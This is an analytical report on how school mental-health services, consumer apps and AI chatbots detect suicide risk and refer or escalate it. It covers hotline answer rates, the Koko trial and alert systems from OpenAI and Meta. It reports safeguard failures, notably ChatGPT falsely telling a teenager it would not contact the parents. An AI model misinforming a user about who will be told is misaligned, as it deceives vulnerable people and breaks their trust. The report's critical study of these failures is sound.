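Cohen and colleagues followed students aged 10 to 18 at five public middle and high schools in Texas and New Mexico in the first half of 2024, without a comparison group. Students filled in questionnaires when they registered and again about one and three months later. The main measure was a ten-question distress scale scored from 0 to 40. The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance and reported where they departed from the plan, which makes it harder to hide disappointing results.

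The distress results cover only a small share of the students. Of the 3,419 who could use the app, 2,804 signed in, and 1,114 both agreed to share their data and completed the first questionnaire. The analysis included only students who had at least one chat after the introductory session. Of these, 43 had distress scores at the start and at one month, and 85 had them at the start and at three months.

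| | Start | Follow-up | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress at one month | 14.3 | 12.4 | 43 |
| Distress at three months | 14.7 | 14.1 | 85 |

The drop was statistically significant at one month but not at three. Both drops were much smaller than the 7.9 points the researchers counted as clinically significant. By that standard, ten of the 85 students were better off at three months and nine were worse off. Depression, anxiety, loneliness and students' expectations of therapy did not change significantly at either point. Hopelessness fell at three months but not at one. Students who used the app more didn't improve more.

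Among the 42 students who started with high distress, the average score fell from about 21 to 17.7 after three months, a statistically significant drop. The service may not have caused this, because people picked for an unusually high score tend to score closer to average the next time, with or without help. The study's averages fit that explanation. The average for all 85 students hardly changed, so the other 43 must have gone up, from about 8.5 to 10.5, which means both groups moved toward the middle. At one month, however, the more distressed students had improved while the less distressed ones stayed about the same, so a short-term benefit remains possible.

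None of these results show whether alerts keep students safe. The researchers measured average distress and didn't estimate how students who triggered an alert would have fared without one. They also didn't count suicide attempts, and the study was too small to detect a difference in them. If 2 percent of students attempt suicide in a year and good escalation would prevent a quarter of those attempts, a randomized trial would need roughly 11,000 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if it randomized whole schools. Alongside has enough students for such a trial, but districts would have to agree to delay the app for the control group.

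During the pilot, any student who reported thoughts of self-harm on the questionnaire triggered an immediate alert to the school with their name. At one school, more than 36 percent of students screened positive. If 400 students had filled in the questionnaire there, that would be at least 144 alerts, or 36 hours of work at 15 minutes each. Cohen and colleagues report that the numbers overwhelmed the counseling staff and made people hesitant to push for the follow-up questionnaires. A school can avoid this by surveying one grade at a time and starting the next only after counselors have seen every flagged student.

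## What happens when an app only gives a hotline number

In a referral-only design, the app shows a hotline number and leaves it to the user to call or text. The user gets help this way only if the software recognizes the risk, the app shows a working number, the user contacts the hotline, someone answers, and the conversation helps.

Each step matters only if the earlier ones succeeded, so the chance of help is a product of conditional probabilities. (The vertical bar means "given that.")

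P(help) = P(recognized) × P(working number | recognized) × P(contact | working number) × P(answered | contact) × P(helped | answered)

The chance that all five steps succeed can be low even when each step usually works. If each succeeds 80 percent of the time, all five succeed only 33 percent of the time.

Figures exist for four of the steps, though they come from different services and years. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) studied Koko, an anonymous app where users post about their troubles and reply to one another. Koko's software recognized 64 percent of the posts that trained coders had labeled as crises. Of the users who saw a list of crisis services and later answered a follow-up question, 39.8 percent said they had tried one. The share falls to 16.1 percent if everyone who didn't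 answer is counted as not having tried one.

For the last two steps, *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's watchdog agency, says 988 answered about 90 percent of calls in September 2025. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) describes a survey in which 88 percent of users said contacting 988 had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. The example below assumes that the app always shows a working number and that everyone who tries a resource calls 988.

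| Step | Chance | People left out of 1,000 in crisis | People left if those who didn't answer tried nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software recognizes the risk | 64% | 640 | 640 |
| App shows a working number | 100% (assumed) | 640 | 640 |
| User makes contact | 39.8% or 16.1% | 255 | 103 |
| Someone answers | 90% | 229 | 93 |
| The conversation helps | 88% | 202 | 82 |

On these figures, the referral helps between 8 and 20 percent of people in crisis. Some of them would have called without the app, so the app's own contribution is smaller. The example combines anonymous young people in 2017 with adults who used 988 years later, so it can't predict how any real app would do, but it does show where most people drop out. The 202 would rise to 224 if 988 answered every call, to 284 if the software recognized 90 percent of crises, or to about 400 if twice as many users made contact.

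### Signs the chatbots missed

An app can't refer someone whose distress it doesn't detect. Common Sense Media (2025), again working with Stanford's Brainstorm Lab, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI using teen accounts. The chatbots did somewhat better when a tester sent a single explicit message, but their safeguards weakened badly in long conversations, which is how teenagers tend to use them. They attributed signs of mental illness to physical causes, followed tangents, and kept offering general advice when they should have urgently referred the teen to a professional. These were 2025 products, so newer versions may do better.

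The 2026 assessment that tested Alongside and Sonar found similar failures in consumer mental health apps. Common Sense Media calls these failures "missed breadcrumbs" because the apps miss signs that are ambiguous individually but alarming together. One tester gave Wysa several signs of an eating disorder, but the app started its crisis procedure only when the tester used a particularly explicit word.

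### Numbers that are missing or wrong

Some apps detected the danger but failed at the next step. One consumer app, which the assessment doesn't name, repeatedly directed testers who disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis line or a professional, but never gave them a number. Finding a hotline is one more task for someone in acute distress, even if it takes most people only a few seconds. The developer could remove that task by adding a line of text.

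Common Sense Media also makes the broader claim that all three consumer apps it tested either ended the conversation or told users to seek help without giving a specific number or other concrete resource. This is hard to reconcile with its own report that Wysa offered testers a safety plan. The finding about the one unnamed app is more specific and probably more reliable.

A number also has to work where the user lives. 988 is a US service, and Wysa reports users in 105 countries. Koko sensibly chose which services to list based on the user's country and problem, but someone has to keep such a list up to date. In 2017 Koko sent US users with eating disorders to the National Eating Disorders Association, whose helpline has since permanently closed. An app that never revised its list would now be giving people the number of a closed helpline. An app written in early 2025 might have told LGBTQ+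 young people to choose 988's dedicated option, which closed that July. US officials have said they are working to restore it.

### How a user could leave Wysa's crisis path

When a user makes a statement about suicide or self-harm, Wysa's consumer app checks whether the crisis is real by offering several options, including "You misunderstood." When testers chose that option, the app asked nothing further and let the conversation move to another topic. It kept no record that the user had said anything worrying.

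Testers who did cooperate wrote a safety plan with Wysa, but when they needed it later the same day, the app couldn't find it and prompted them to write another. In all the consumer apps, a user could disclose suicidal thoughts, start a new chat and find that nothing from the earlier conversation had carried over.

Denials are hard for any service to handle because some are true, but the Koko trial shows why an app shouldn't simply believe them. Koko also let users say it had misread their post, but it showed them the crisis services anyway. Among those who said they weren't in crisis and later answered the follow-up question, 40.7 percent reported trying one of the services, about the same rate as in the trial as a whole.

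Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that many of the people who denied being in crisis may have been in crisis but didn't want to admit it. Or some people may have tapped "yes" to the follow-up question without having contacted anyone, in which case the trial's other figures are too high as well. Either way, leaving a hotline number on the screen after a denial has almost no downside. Alongside goes further by having a clinician read the chat within 24 hours, which requires staff.

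Jo Aggarwal, Wysa's chief executive, objected that the researchers had tested the free consumer app rather than the version for young people that Wysa sells to institutions. She told Prothero that the free app is a self-help tool for adults and "not a crisis service," with safety procedures designed for that purpose. She said Wysa had since fixed the problem with retrieving safety plans, and she denied that the app was unsafe.

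A self-help app can't do everything a crisis line does. The argument that Wysa is meant for adults is weaker, because its terms allow users aged 13 and older, Apple's App Store rates it for ages nine and up, and the app doesn't ask how old anyone is. Whatever the company intends the app for, some users will tell it they are suicidal, and those who tap "You misunderstood" need a second question whether they are adults or teenagers.

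### How many people use the number

In its first trial, Koko randomly assigned everyone who signed up between August 10 and September 20, 2017, a total of 39,450 people, to one of two versions of its app. Of these, 29,304 posted something, and Koko classified posts by 1,580 of them as possible crises. When Koko's software was less than 95 percent confident, three trained moderators judged the post, taking 77 seconds on average. Their job was to classify posts, and nobody contacted the writers' families.

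All 1,580 people saw a list of crisis services. The 805 in the control group then went back to using Koko as usual. The app asked the other 775 how likely they were to try the services, and only 21.8 percent of those who later answered the follow-up chose "very likely." The rest saw a menu of common reasons for not using a crisis line. Tapping a reason brought up a short, sympathetic message with some facts. The reasons they chose were:

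- "I just want to chat" (53.1 percent)
- not wanting the police called (42.5 percent)
- thoughts that felt too intense (30.7 percent)
- not trusting professionals (19.7 percent)
- not having a phone (13.7 percent)

At least five hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had tried any of the resources. The table's counts of people who had tried one were calculated from the published percentages.

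| | List only | List plus question and messages |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the list | 805 | 775 |
| Answered the follow-up | 327 | 325 |
| Said they had tried a resource | 130 | 159 |
| Share of those who answered | 39.8% | 48.9% |
| Share of everyone in the group | 16.1% | 20.5% |

The extra question and messages raised reported use by 23 percent, or about one more person for every 11 who answered. If we count people who didn't answer as not having tried, the increase is one more person for every 23 in the group. This is a useful gain from a few screens of text that cost almost nothing to show.

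Because 58.7 percent of participants never replied, the missing answers could change the result. For example, the benefit would disappear if 30 percent of nonrespondents in the group that got the messages had used a resource, compared with 37 percent in the control group. The two groups dropped out at similar rates, so there is no obvious reason to expect that imbalance, and the researchers got nearly the same result when they estimated the missing answers statistically. The absolute level of use is far less certain than the difference between the groups. In the control group, it could be anywhere from 16 to about 75 percent, depending on what the nonrespondents did.

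The replies were also imprecise, because "tried" could mean a long conversation with a counselor or just opening and closing a web page. Of the 130 people in the control group who said yes, about 47 named Crisis Text Line and about 15 named a suicide hotline. The researchers don't know which service about 57 of them tried. An app that offers only a number to call may get much less use than 39.8 percent suggests, because many of these users preferred to text.

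It isn't clear which part of the intervention worked. Neither the number of messages people read nor the topics they chose made a detectable difference. Being asked about their intentions may have been enough to make some people act. Those intentions were also a poor guide to what people did later, since 43.3 percent of those who said they were unlikely to use a service later reported using one, compared with 69 percent of those who said they were very likely to.

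One of the messages told users that emergency services are sent in less than 1 percent of cases. In the more recent 988 data described earlier, the rate was 1.87 percent. That is still rare, but an app should give users who fear the police an accurate, current figure if it is to earn their trust.

Koko's co-founder, Robert Morris, worked on this trial and on a second one, *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023), a randomized test of a single-session intervention inside social media. The second paper starts from the observation that many platforms automatically show a hotline when someone searches for or posts about suicide. Because both trials have ties to Koko, a test on an unconnected platform would add a lot. Researchers have also applied the idea to apps that ask people about suicidal thoughts during the day. *Automated Real-Time Tool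 for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that responds by asking what is stopping the person from using a service such as 988, then addresses that reason. Two of the researchers behind the Koko trial also worked on ResourceBot.

### Whether anyone answers

In 2020, someone referred to the US lifeline could easily get no answer by chat or text. The lifeline answered only about 30 percent of chats and, according to Swaminathan and colleagues, 56 percent of texts.

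The service has improved greatly since then. GAO analyzed monthly data from July 2022, when 988 launched, through September 2025.

| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share answered | Rose from 83% to 90% | 82% to 100%, depending on the month | 70% to 99%, depending on the month |
| Average wait, depending on the month | 31 to 39 seconds | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |
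| Time before the contact goes to a national backup center | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Share answered by a local center, September 2025 | 83% | 43% | 39% |

Calling is the most predictable way to reach a counselor. Text and chat can be just as quick in some months, but they got much slower when demand jumped in June and July 2024, and their answer rates dipped again from June through September 2025. Text conversations also take longer than calls, so each counselor is free less often. This matters particularly for app users, who may well prefer to text because they are already typing on a phone.

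In September 2025, 988 routed 460,264 calls to crisis centers. At a 90 percent answer rate, about 46,000 of them went unanswered, or roughly 1,500 a day. Some of those callers changed their minds or lost the connection. According to *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics* (2026) from SAMHSA, the federal agency that oversees the line, timing starts only after the caller chooses a service from the opening menu, so the official figures don't count someone who hangs up during the menu as an unanswered call.

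Where people live also affects who answers them. In the median state, local centers answered 60 percent of texts and 55 percent of chats in September 2025. The rest went to the national backup, where counselors can help with the immediate crisis but know less about nearby services. The Spanish-language service has no backup, so people can wait in its queue indefinitely. More recent figures exist only for calls. *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), by the US health policy organization KFF, found that local centers in 26 states answered at least 90 percent of calls in May 2026. Rates ranged from 62 percent in Washington, DC, to 99 percent in Mississippi and Rhode Island.

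Total demand in March 2026 was 15 percent higher than a year earlier, and about three in four centers reported staffing shortages in a 2025 survey. Every app that shows the hotline number relies on the counselors at these centers, whether or not its maker helps pay for them.

### Whether the conversation helps

SAMHSA's researchers spoke with 437 adults who had contacted the 988 crisis line. According to Pew Charitable Trusts, about 98 percent said it had helped, and 88 percent said it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. Two-thirds had made a plan with the counselor for future suicidal thoughts, and this group was more likely than the others to say the line had helped and had kept them from acting.

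These answers probably overstate how much the service helps. Nobody could interview callers who had died, and people whose call went badly may have been less willing to discuss it. Callers also can't know for certain what they would have done without the call. If the conversation helped half of the people who got through instead of 88 percent, the number of people helped in the example at the start of this section would be 115 or 46, depending on how many made contact.

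*988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (Shastri, 2026) reports on a study in the medical journal JAMA that used death records, which don't depend on callers' memories. The researchers used death certificates from 1999 to 2022 to project how many young people would have died by suicide without 988, then compared the projection with the actual number through December 2024. There were 4,372 fewer deaths than projected, or 11 percent.

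In news accounts, Shastri gives the ages as 15 to 23, while Pew Charitable Trusts and KFF give 15 to 34. The wider range must be right. If 4,372 is 11 percent of the projected deaths, about 35,000 people actually died in two and a half years, or 14,000 a year. That is more than twice the roughly 6,000 deaths a year among Americans aged 12 to 24 before the pandemic.

The study's main weakness is that it has to estimate how many people would have died by suicide after July 2022 without 988. The US suicide rate had risen for most of the previous two decades, so a model based on those years may project too many deaths. To test for this, the researchers compared the gap between projected and actual deaths across groups. It was larger in the ten states where calls had grown most and smaller among people over 65, who use the line less. England, which had no comparable line, showed no similar change.

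Those comparisons make it more likely that 988 deserves some of the credit, but they can't separate its effect from that of other changes, since states with busy call centers may also have built better crisis services. KFF reports that the use of mobile crisis teams rose 40 percent from its 2022 level. An easier number, more counselors and more local teams may well have saved lives together, but that doesn't mean an app saves lives by displaying the number.

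There is much less research on text and chat, the kind of contact that Koko's users chose most often. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a broad survey of the research, found only seven studies of text-based crisis support, from three regions.

### The case for telling no one

Some people use an app because it won't tell anyone. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) says teenagers often avoid in-person care partly because they fear it will automatically involve their caregivers, and many with suicidal thoughts don't look for help until the crisis is severe. A teenager may tell an anonymous app something they would never write on a school account. Giving only a hotline number also lets the user decide whether to call, which matters to anyone whose home is unsafe or who has had a bad experience with the police.

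Many Koko users avoided the crisis lines the app had offered because they didn't want the police called, so fear of the police is a weaker argument for referral than it first appears. A referral-only app never sends an officer itself, but it refers people to a service that occasionally does, and those most afraid of that may not contact it. Telling them how rarely this happens could help more than giving a hotline number alone.

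False alarms are a stronger reason for an app to only refer users. Of the 1,580 Koko users with a possible crisis, 281 said the system had misread them and 264 said they had written about someone else. If Koko had notified parents automatically, up to 545 families could have received an alarming message about a child who wasn't in danger, although some of those denials were probably false. Because Koko only made referrals, those users just saw a list they could ignore. A trained reviewer could also prevent many false alarms, but the service would have to pay for one.

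Referral costs so little that it can reach far more people. Wysa reports more than 6 million users, while Alongside and Sonar together reach about 125,000 young people. If 1 percent of each group had a crisis in a given year, that would be 60,000 people on Wysa and 1,250 on the school services. If referral helped only 8 percent of the Wysa users in crisis, it would help 4,800 people, nearly four times as many as the school services could help if they never failed.

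That comparison favors Wysa because its total probably includes many people who no longer open the app, and because a referral adds little for someone who already knows the number. In a July 2026 poll by NAMI (2026), a US mental health advocacy group, 74 percent of adults had heard of 988. A reminder at the right moment may still prompt some of them to call, but the Koko trial can't show how many, because both groups saw the list. Reach is a good reason for every chatbot to show a number, but a much weaker reason to offer nothing else.

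### When the next step is too much

The main objection to referral alone is that it relies on people to seek help themselves when they may be least able to act. Jaroszewski and colleagues describe "help negation", in which suicidal people refuse or avoid help. Suicidal thoughts and the accompanying distress may make it harder to solve problems, so avoiding everyone can seem like the best option. Roughly a third of the reluctant Koko users said their thoughts were too intense to share. In the NAMI poll, about seven in ten adults said they would contact 988 in a mental health crisis, but about two in ten of the Koko users who were apparently in crisis said they were very likely to use the services on the screen.

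The two groups differ too much for that contrast to prove anything. The poll covered adults imagining a crisis in 2026, while Koko's users were mostly young, preferred an anonymous app and answered five years before 988 existed. The trial's data give the objection only mixed support. High-risk users were no less likely than others to say they would use the services. They made up a slightly larger share of those who didn't answer the follow-up (50.6 percent) than of those who did (45.8 percent), but that difference could be chance. It's plausible that the people in most danger find the next step hardest, but nobody has shown it clearly.

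The most common reason for not using a crisis line, given by more than half of the reluctant users, was that they just wanted to chat, which they were already doing. To follow the referral, they would have had to leave a conversation they liked, open another service and explain everything again to a stranger. A consumer app could make this easier by letting a counselor join the existing chat, similar to Sonar, where coaches are present from the start, but it would then need counselors instead of only referring users elsewhere.

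In staffed escalation, the user doesn't have to make the call, but some people may stop confiding in an app once they know it might contact someone. Suppose a staffed service reaches 90 percent of the people it recognizes as being in crisis. With referral, about 36 percent would reach a counselor, using the more favorable Koko figure and 988's answer rate for calls. Staffed escalation would still reach more people unless it deterred at least 60 percent of those in crisis from disclosing it. With the less favorable Koko figure, it would have to deter about 84 percent. Those are very large effects, though a conversation that someone chose may help more than an unwanted phone call to their parents.

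No study has directly compared referral with staffed escalation. The 2017 Koko trial compared a referral with a more persuasive one, and the assessment of Alongside, Sonar and the consumer apps used researchers posing as young people. A useful trial would randomly assign people to a referral or a staffed service before they wrote anything, tell them who might read their messages, and count how many disclosed a crisis and how many spoke to a trained person within a day. If 40 percent of people in crisis reached a trained person with referral and 60 percent did with staffed escalation, about 100 people in crisis in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Finding those 200 people could mean enrolling many thousands, because only a small share of users have a crisis, and detecting a difference in suicide attempts would take far more participants.

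## Consumer chatbots that alert a parent or chosen contact

Until September 2025, ChatGPT gave a suicidal teenager a referral and told no one. Its maker, OpenAI, introduced alerts to parents that month, a few weeks after a lawsuit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes the process:

1. A parent or teenager invites the other to link their ChatGPT accounts, and the other accepts.
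2. Software looks for signs in the teenager's conversations that they might be thinking about harming themselves.
3. A "small team of specially trained people" reviews what the software flags.
4. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push notification, unless the parent has opted out.

OpenAI's announcements and help pages don't include the number of reviewers, their qualifications or their working hours. In August 2026, OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders when it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the company may also alert a parent when it deactivates a teenager's account over conversations about violence.

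The alert gives the type of concern and may list places to get help. It never includes the conversation, which protects anything else private the teenager wrote but leaves the parent with little idea of what happened. *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that, according to a company representative, OpenAI had committed to sending these alerts in less than an hour. That limit is much longer than the three and a half minutes GoGuardian claims, and the parent still has to notice the message.

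At launch, OpenAI was working out when to contact emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent. On its current help page, the company tells parents to call emergency services themselves and describes no process for calling on their behalf.

In OpenAI's system, a trained person reviews the flag, as in staffed escalation, but the parent gets an automatic message, as in a notification-only design. OpenAI doesn't describe any check that the parent has read the message. A parent who does see it has to handle the situation from then on, usually without training.

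### A contact that adults choose

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced on May 7 that adult users can also name someone to be alerted. A user picks one adult, such as a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. If software later detects a serious concern about suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify their contact and suggests ways for the user to reach out to the contact themselves. Reviewers then read the exchange and decide whether to send an alert. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour.

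The warning gives the user a chance to reach out first and makes the alert less of a surprise. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a user who gets no warning can assume the conversation won't go to human review under this feature. Someone determined not to involve anyone could close the app after the warning, but the review can still go ahead.

The contact receives a short message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in. OpenAI tells contacts they aren't responsible for keeping the person safe, and it tells users not to rely on the feature as an emergency service. It doesn't offer the feature on business or education accounts.

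Allowing only one contact is an avoidable weakness, because adding a second or third makes it more likely that someone sees the alert in time, as it does on a school's alert list. OpenAI also lets a teenager link to only one parent at a time. Adding recipients would not require more reviewers, but each recipient would learn something sensitive about the user.

### What Meta, Google and others do

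Meta alerts parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account when the teenager repeatedly searches for suicide or self-harm terms within a short time. In July, it extended the idea to conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. The Instagram alerts became available worldwide in August, according to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026).

In *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), Meta promises that a person will review every flagged chat before an alert goes out "as we continue to improve our detection." That wording would allow Meta to drop the review later. If a teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent. The chatbot alerts started in the US, UK, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer them to all supervising parents by the end of 2026.

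In April 2026, Google announced that its Gemini chatbot would respond to a possible suicide or self-harm crisis with a card that lets the user call, text, chat or visit a hotline's website with one touch. The card stays on screen for the rest of the conversation, according to Health Tech World's *Google quietly updates Gemini’s crisis response as lawsuits mount* (2026). This could help with the step where most of the Koko users dropped out, but the user still has to press the button. *Google is putting a crisis hotline inside its Gemini AI chatbot* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Google also committed $30 million over three years to help hotlines expand.

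Tech Brew (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude also shows a list of mental health resources when a user mentions suicide or self-harm. Character.AI, whose users talk with fictional characters, introduced parental controls in March 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It's unclear whether those controls now include an alert about suicide.

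| Service | Does a person read the flag? | Who hears about it | Users covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT parental alerts | Yes, for self-harm and eating disorders | One linked parent or guardian | Teenagers with linked accounts |
| ChatGPT Trusted Contact | Yes | One adult the user chose | Adults with personal accounts who set it up |
| Meta AI parental alerts | Yes, for now | Supervising parents | Teenagers under Instagram supervision, in four countries at launch |
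| Gemini hotline card | No reviewer announced | Only the user | Anyone whose chat suggests a crisis |
| Claude resource list | No reviewer announced | Only the user | Anyone who mentions suicide or self-harm |

### More than a million people a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company said this initial analysis might change. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025), so the estimate comes to 1.2 million people a week.

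If the software flagged each of them once a week and raised no false alarms, reviewing every flag for 15 minutes would take about 300,000 hours a week. OpenAI would need 7,500 reviewers working 40 hours a week, before allowing for breaks or holidays. At five minutes per flag, it would need 2,500. ChatGPT has since passed a billion weekly users, which would raise those figures by a quarter if the share at risk stayed the same.

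False alarms would add far more work. Software that caught 90 percent of the 1.2 million and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else would raise about 9 million flags a week, and only 12 percent of them would be correct. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in a footnote, comparing it to screening for a rare disease.

Brittani Phillips, the Florida counselor, had 19 severe alerts from 393 users in roughly the first six months of a school year. At 15 minutes each, reading them took less than five hours. If 0.15 percent of her users had triggered an alert each week, she would have had about 15 over the same period. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that ChatGPT's problem is the number of users rather than an unusually high rate of crisis among them. Phillips also had time to spend an evening on the phone with one boy's mother. OpenAI would need 90,000 reviewers to spend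 three hours on each of 1.2 million people.

OpenAI avoids most of this work because only some users have a parent or trusted contact to alert. If 1 percent of its 800 million users did, and they were in crisis at the average rate, reviewers would get 12,000 real flags a week. Reading those would take 75 full-time people, a large but realistic team. OpenAI can also set a higher threshold for review, but it would then miss more people in crisis. The number of linked accounts isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's "small team" is large enough.

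### Whether the alerts arrive

Common Sense Media's research arm tested the parental alerts between July and September 2026 for *ChatGPT for Teens* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026). Researchers created more than a dozen new accounts with teenage ages, linked each to a parent account, and posed as four teenagers: one who was suicidal, one who was harming herself and two who had eating disorders. Each conversation lasted between a few minutes and an hour and included explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

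Alerts did arrive in a separate set of tests on two accounts registered to 13-year-olds, which the researchers used for weeks:

| | Before ChatGPT for Teens | After ChatGPT for Teens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists judged to warrant a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts received | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days | Both under an hour |

Many of the 251 worrying prompts came from the same account on the same subject, and a parent needs to be told about a crisis only once. The two alerts therefore don't mean that the system caught less than 1 percent of crises. The lack of any reminder is a better criticism. OpenAI sent one alert about self-harm and one about eating, then nothing more as both kinds of conversation continued. The alerts also didn't give the time of the conversation, so a parent who opened one in the morning couldn't tell whether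 the conversation had happened the night before or ten minutes earlier.

OpenAI disputed the results. A spokesperson told Reuters that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active (*OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, carried by Geo News, 2026). The company says it checks a parent's identity before completing a link, which can take several hours. Its representative asked Tech Times to imagine the company connecting a teenager to the wrong parent, "or even worse, a bad actor." OpenAI told the researchers about the wait when it reviewed a draft of their assessment, then updated a help page to mention it.

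This is a serious objection to the test of new accounts. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that some of the accounts had been linked for longer than the roughly three hours OpenAI said was necessary and others for less, but it didn't publish how many were in each group. A system that caught one in four such conversations would have a 3 percent chance of missing all of them if alerts were active on 12 accounts (0.75¹²), but a 32 percent chance if alerts were active on only four (0.75⁴).

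The researchers concluded that alerts seem to depend on weeks of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a single disclosure is. That's possible, but the accounts that produced alerts had also been linked for longer, so the tests don't separate the two explanations. The researchers warn that a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework for months may get no more protection than a new user. They could test this by linking an account, using it only for homework for two weeks, and then disclosing a crisis.

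The linking delay can't easily explain the alert that took three days. Both later alerts met OpenAI's one-hour target, which is encouraging, but two alerts are far too few to show that OpenAI usually meets it. When the organization that tested these alerts also tested Alongside and Sonar, a person phoned the guardian within 15 minutes.

ChatGPT also gave some teenagers false information about the alerts. In one linked account with notifications turned on, it wrote that it wouldn't contact the user's parents. A teenager who believed that might say more, but would have good reason to feel betrayed when their parents got the alert. OpenAI could make ChatGPT give teenagers the same warning it gives adults with a trusted contact.

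If an alert fails, the chatbot can still refer the user to a crisis hotline, but these referrals also became less reliable. Of the responses to suicide and self-harm prompts that warranted a crisis resource, 88 percent named a hotline before ChatGPT for Teens was introduced and 77 percent did afterward. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the teen features may not have caused the drop.

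### Teenagers without a linked parent

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media called the controls "a good starting point for parents" when OpenAI launched them. Even with perfect alerts, they do nothing for a teenager whose parent never links an account. Either the parent or the teenager can end the link at any time, although OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does so.

OpenAI uses software to estimate users' ages and automatically apply teen protections to suspected minors. The software doesn't give OpenAI a parent to alert, and it didn't work in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests. Over seven days, researchers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds to send about 1,000 prompts in which they talked about middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version.

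### When the parent is the danger

One of the four fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would hurt her if ChatGPT contacted him. Even an alert that worked perfectly would have gone to whichever parent had linked the account, possibly him. She could unlink the account, but OpenAI would then notify that parent.

Tech Edition (2025) pointed out at launch that OpenAI hadn't explained what it would do if the parent was abusive, and its current help page still doesn't. OpenAI promises to share only what a parent needs to protect the teenager, which may keep the worst details from an abuser but still reveals that the teenager has been talking about self-harm. OpenAI's reviewers are in a good position to spot the problem because they see the situation before an alert is sent. They would need permission to hold the alert back and another adult to contact. Sonar's staff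 have both when they decide that calling a parent would be wrong. Letting teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counselor, would give OpenAI's reviewers someone else to contact.

### False alarms and adults' privacy

Both companies accept false alarms to miss fewer crises. OpenAI argues that alerting a parent is better than staying silent, and Meta's policy on ambiguous chats also favors alerting. For most families, a mistaken alert means a frightening message and an awkward talk, which is much less harmful than a mistaken police visit. But a teenager who feels wrongly accused can unlink the account, and then the parent won't be alerted to a later, real crisis.

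Adults have also objected to OpenAI's safety measures. *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"* describes a backlash that began when the company started sending sensitive conversations to a model with stricter safeguards. Trusted Contact partly answers that objection because adults choose whether to turn it on and who receives the alerts, and they can remove that person at any time. A reviewer may still read a very private conversation, which someone could reasonably find worse than a friend receiving a two-sentence message.

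Meta is building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests that an adult or teenager is at imminent risk of suicide. This would leave adults less choice than an alert to a contact they picked themselves. Meta already contacts emergency services about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in the year before its announcement. It doesn't report how many of those people were in danger or how many responders found. It also hasn't said whether anyone will talk to the chatbot user before contacting emergency services, as a 988 counselor would.

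## What happens to a flag when no one is on duty

An alert to a parent, school or trusted contact helps only if someone reads it in time. Sometimes a company has assigned nobody to read alerts. In other cases, the person assigned is asleep, has changed employers, has hundreds of other alerts to read or works for a service that has just closed. The person who wrote the message can't tell these failures apart, because no one gets in touch, but they need different remedies.

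### When reading flags is nobody's job

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had no parental alerts at the time. That August, the company said it flagged users' threats to harm others but didn't refer self-harm conversations to law enforcement, according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025).

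In the *First Amended Complaint* in *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image he sent. Between September 2024 and April 2025, it allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. According to the complaint, weekly flags rose from two or three in December to more than 20 in April. ChatGPT's memory had allegedly recorded that he was 16, and his sessions often ran past 2 a.m. The parents say OpenAI could have stopped these conversations or sent them to a human reviewer, but chose not to use those tools for suicide and self-harm.

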